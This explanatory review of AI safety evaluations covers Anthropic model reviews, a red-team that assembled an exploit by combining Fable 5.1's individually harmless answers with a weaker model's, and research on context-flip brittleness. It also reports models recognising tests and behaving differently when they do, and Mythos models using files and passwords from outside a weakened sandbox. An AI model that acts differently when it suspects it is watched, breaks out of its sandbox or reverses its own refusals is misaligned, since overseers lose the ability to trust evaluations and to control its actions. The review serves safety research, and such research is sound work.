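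Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes agreed to requests it had already refused. It was also slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. On the API, it did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism.

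Attackers can sometimes combine responses that are harmless individually into something harmful. The company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) from that model alone. In four sessions, however, its testers got one by combining material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a less capable model. Nearly everything Fable 5.1 supplied was acceptable on its own under Anthropic's policy, so a judge that scores each response separately would flag little in these sessions. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little to the danger.

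### When the usual safe answer is wrong

Many tests treat one kind of response as safe in every situation. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) examines what happens when a change in the situation changes which response is safe. An AI agent that manages a file server should normally leave running programs alone, but doing so is harmful if one of them is encrypting everybody's files for ransom.

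They took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety test called PacifAIst and asked 12 models each of them twice, the second time with an update that made a different answer right. They then calculated how often a model that had been right the first time gave the same answer again:

```
brittleness = repeated old answers after the update
              / correct answers before the update
```

The average was 32.4%, compared with 15.1% for similar updates to common-sense questions. In dilemmas about dividing scarce resources, all 12 models answered more than 90% correctly before the update, but their brittleness ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The more accurate models were, if anything, more brittle, with a correlation of 0.57, though with only 12 models the true correlation could easily be much lower.

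The models had usually noticed the update. Choi and Kwon analysed 121 failed written answers from 11 of the models, and ten of these models mentioned the update every time. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned it in only 59% of its answers, so its high brittleness may partly come from poor comprehension. The models most often failed because they ruled out a type of action whatever the circumstances.

People who checked a sample of the updates judged 94.3% of them valid, so faulty updates could explain only about six points of the 32.4%. The comparison with common-sense questions is less secure because those questions differ in subject and in the number of possible answers. For Qwen3-32B, the difference was only 0.8 points. Models' choices from a list are easier to score than their real behaviour but may not match it. Still, on the original dilemmas alone, Llama-3.1-8B would have ranked among the safest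 of these models on scarce resources, at 96% correct.

### Recognising the test

A chatbot that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during tests than in use. Developers look for this awareness in the model's text and internal activations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a judge score transcripts of its behavioural tests from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

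Counting only the times a model mentions a test could miss many cases where it recognizes one. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that this awareness increases later in training and is shifting towards forms that don't appear in the text. It suggests that Anthropic may have contributed to this shift by accidentally training some models on what their written reasoning looked like.

It is less clear how much the awareness matters. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates whether it made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A simple calculation gives an idea of what is possible. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and that recognition is unrelated to how dangerous the request is. Then

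```
failure rate in real use = reported rate / (1 - share of tests recognised)
```

If the reported rate is 0.47%, a model that recognises 43% of tests would have a failure rate of 0.82% in real use, and one that recognises 95% would have a failure rate of 9.4%. Moderate awareness of being tested would therefore not overturn a good result, but near-perfect awareness could. The assumption about dangerous requests is doubtful, because openly harmful requests are probably the easiest to recognise as tests.

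Evidence on whether models behave better when they suspect a test is mixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model is not supposed to leave. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 also suspected tests more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement could come from behaving better when it suspected a test. But Opus 5.5 used outside files or passwords in only 3.3% of scenarios, and it and Mythos 5.1 suspected tests at almost the same rate (35% and 36%). Those rates don't apply directly to the sandbox scenarios, but if the two models' rates were also similar there, test awareness alone can't explain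 the difference between them.

A blogger's small experiment, *What does Claude do when it knows you're watching?*, varied the wording of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 7 of 150 responses to threatening prompts and in none of the responses to neutral ones. The number of hedging phrases per response stayed the same. The experiment is mildly reassuring about style, but it didn't measure harmful responses.

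A more useful experiment for harmlessness would give a model the same harmful requests in two forms, one that looks like a test and one copied from real use, and compare the failure rates. The tester would still have to check that the model identified the second form as real use.

### What red-teaming is still good for

No number of failed attacks proves a chatbot harmless, but red-teaming is still useful because a single successful attack, such as AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5, disproves a claim that the safeguards always hold.

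Failed attacks are also useful evidence when the effort behind them is known. Professional testers tried for 74 hours and failed to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, so it would be hard to claim that the model would give one to anyone who asked. Their failure is much weaker evidence that a well-funded group would also fail if it had six months.

The details of the failures are often more useful than the rate. Anthropic learned from the transcripts that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse an explicit request and then give related practical details, and that the claude.ai system prompt greatly reduced this. A developer can train a model to stop such a specific behavior. Testers then need new requests to check whether the training worked, since a model may learn to refuse the old requests without changing how it treats similar ones.
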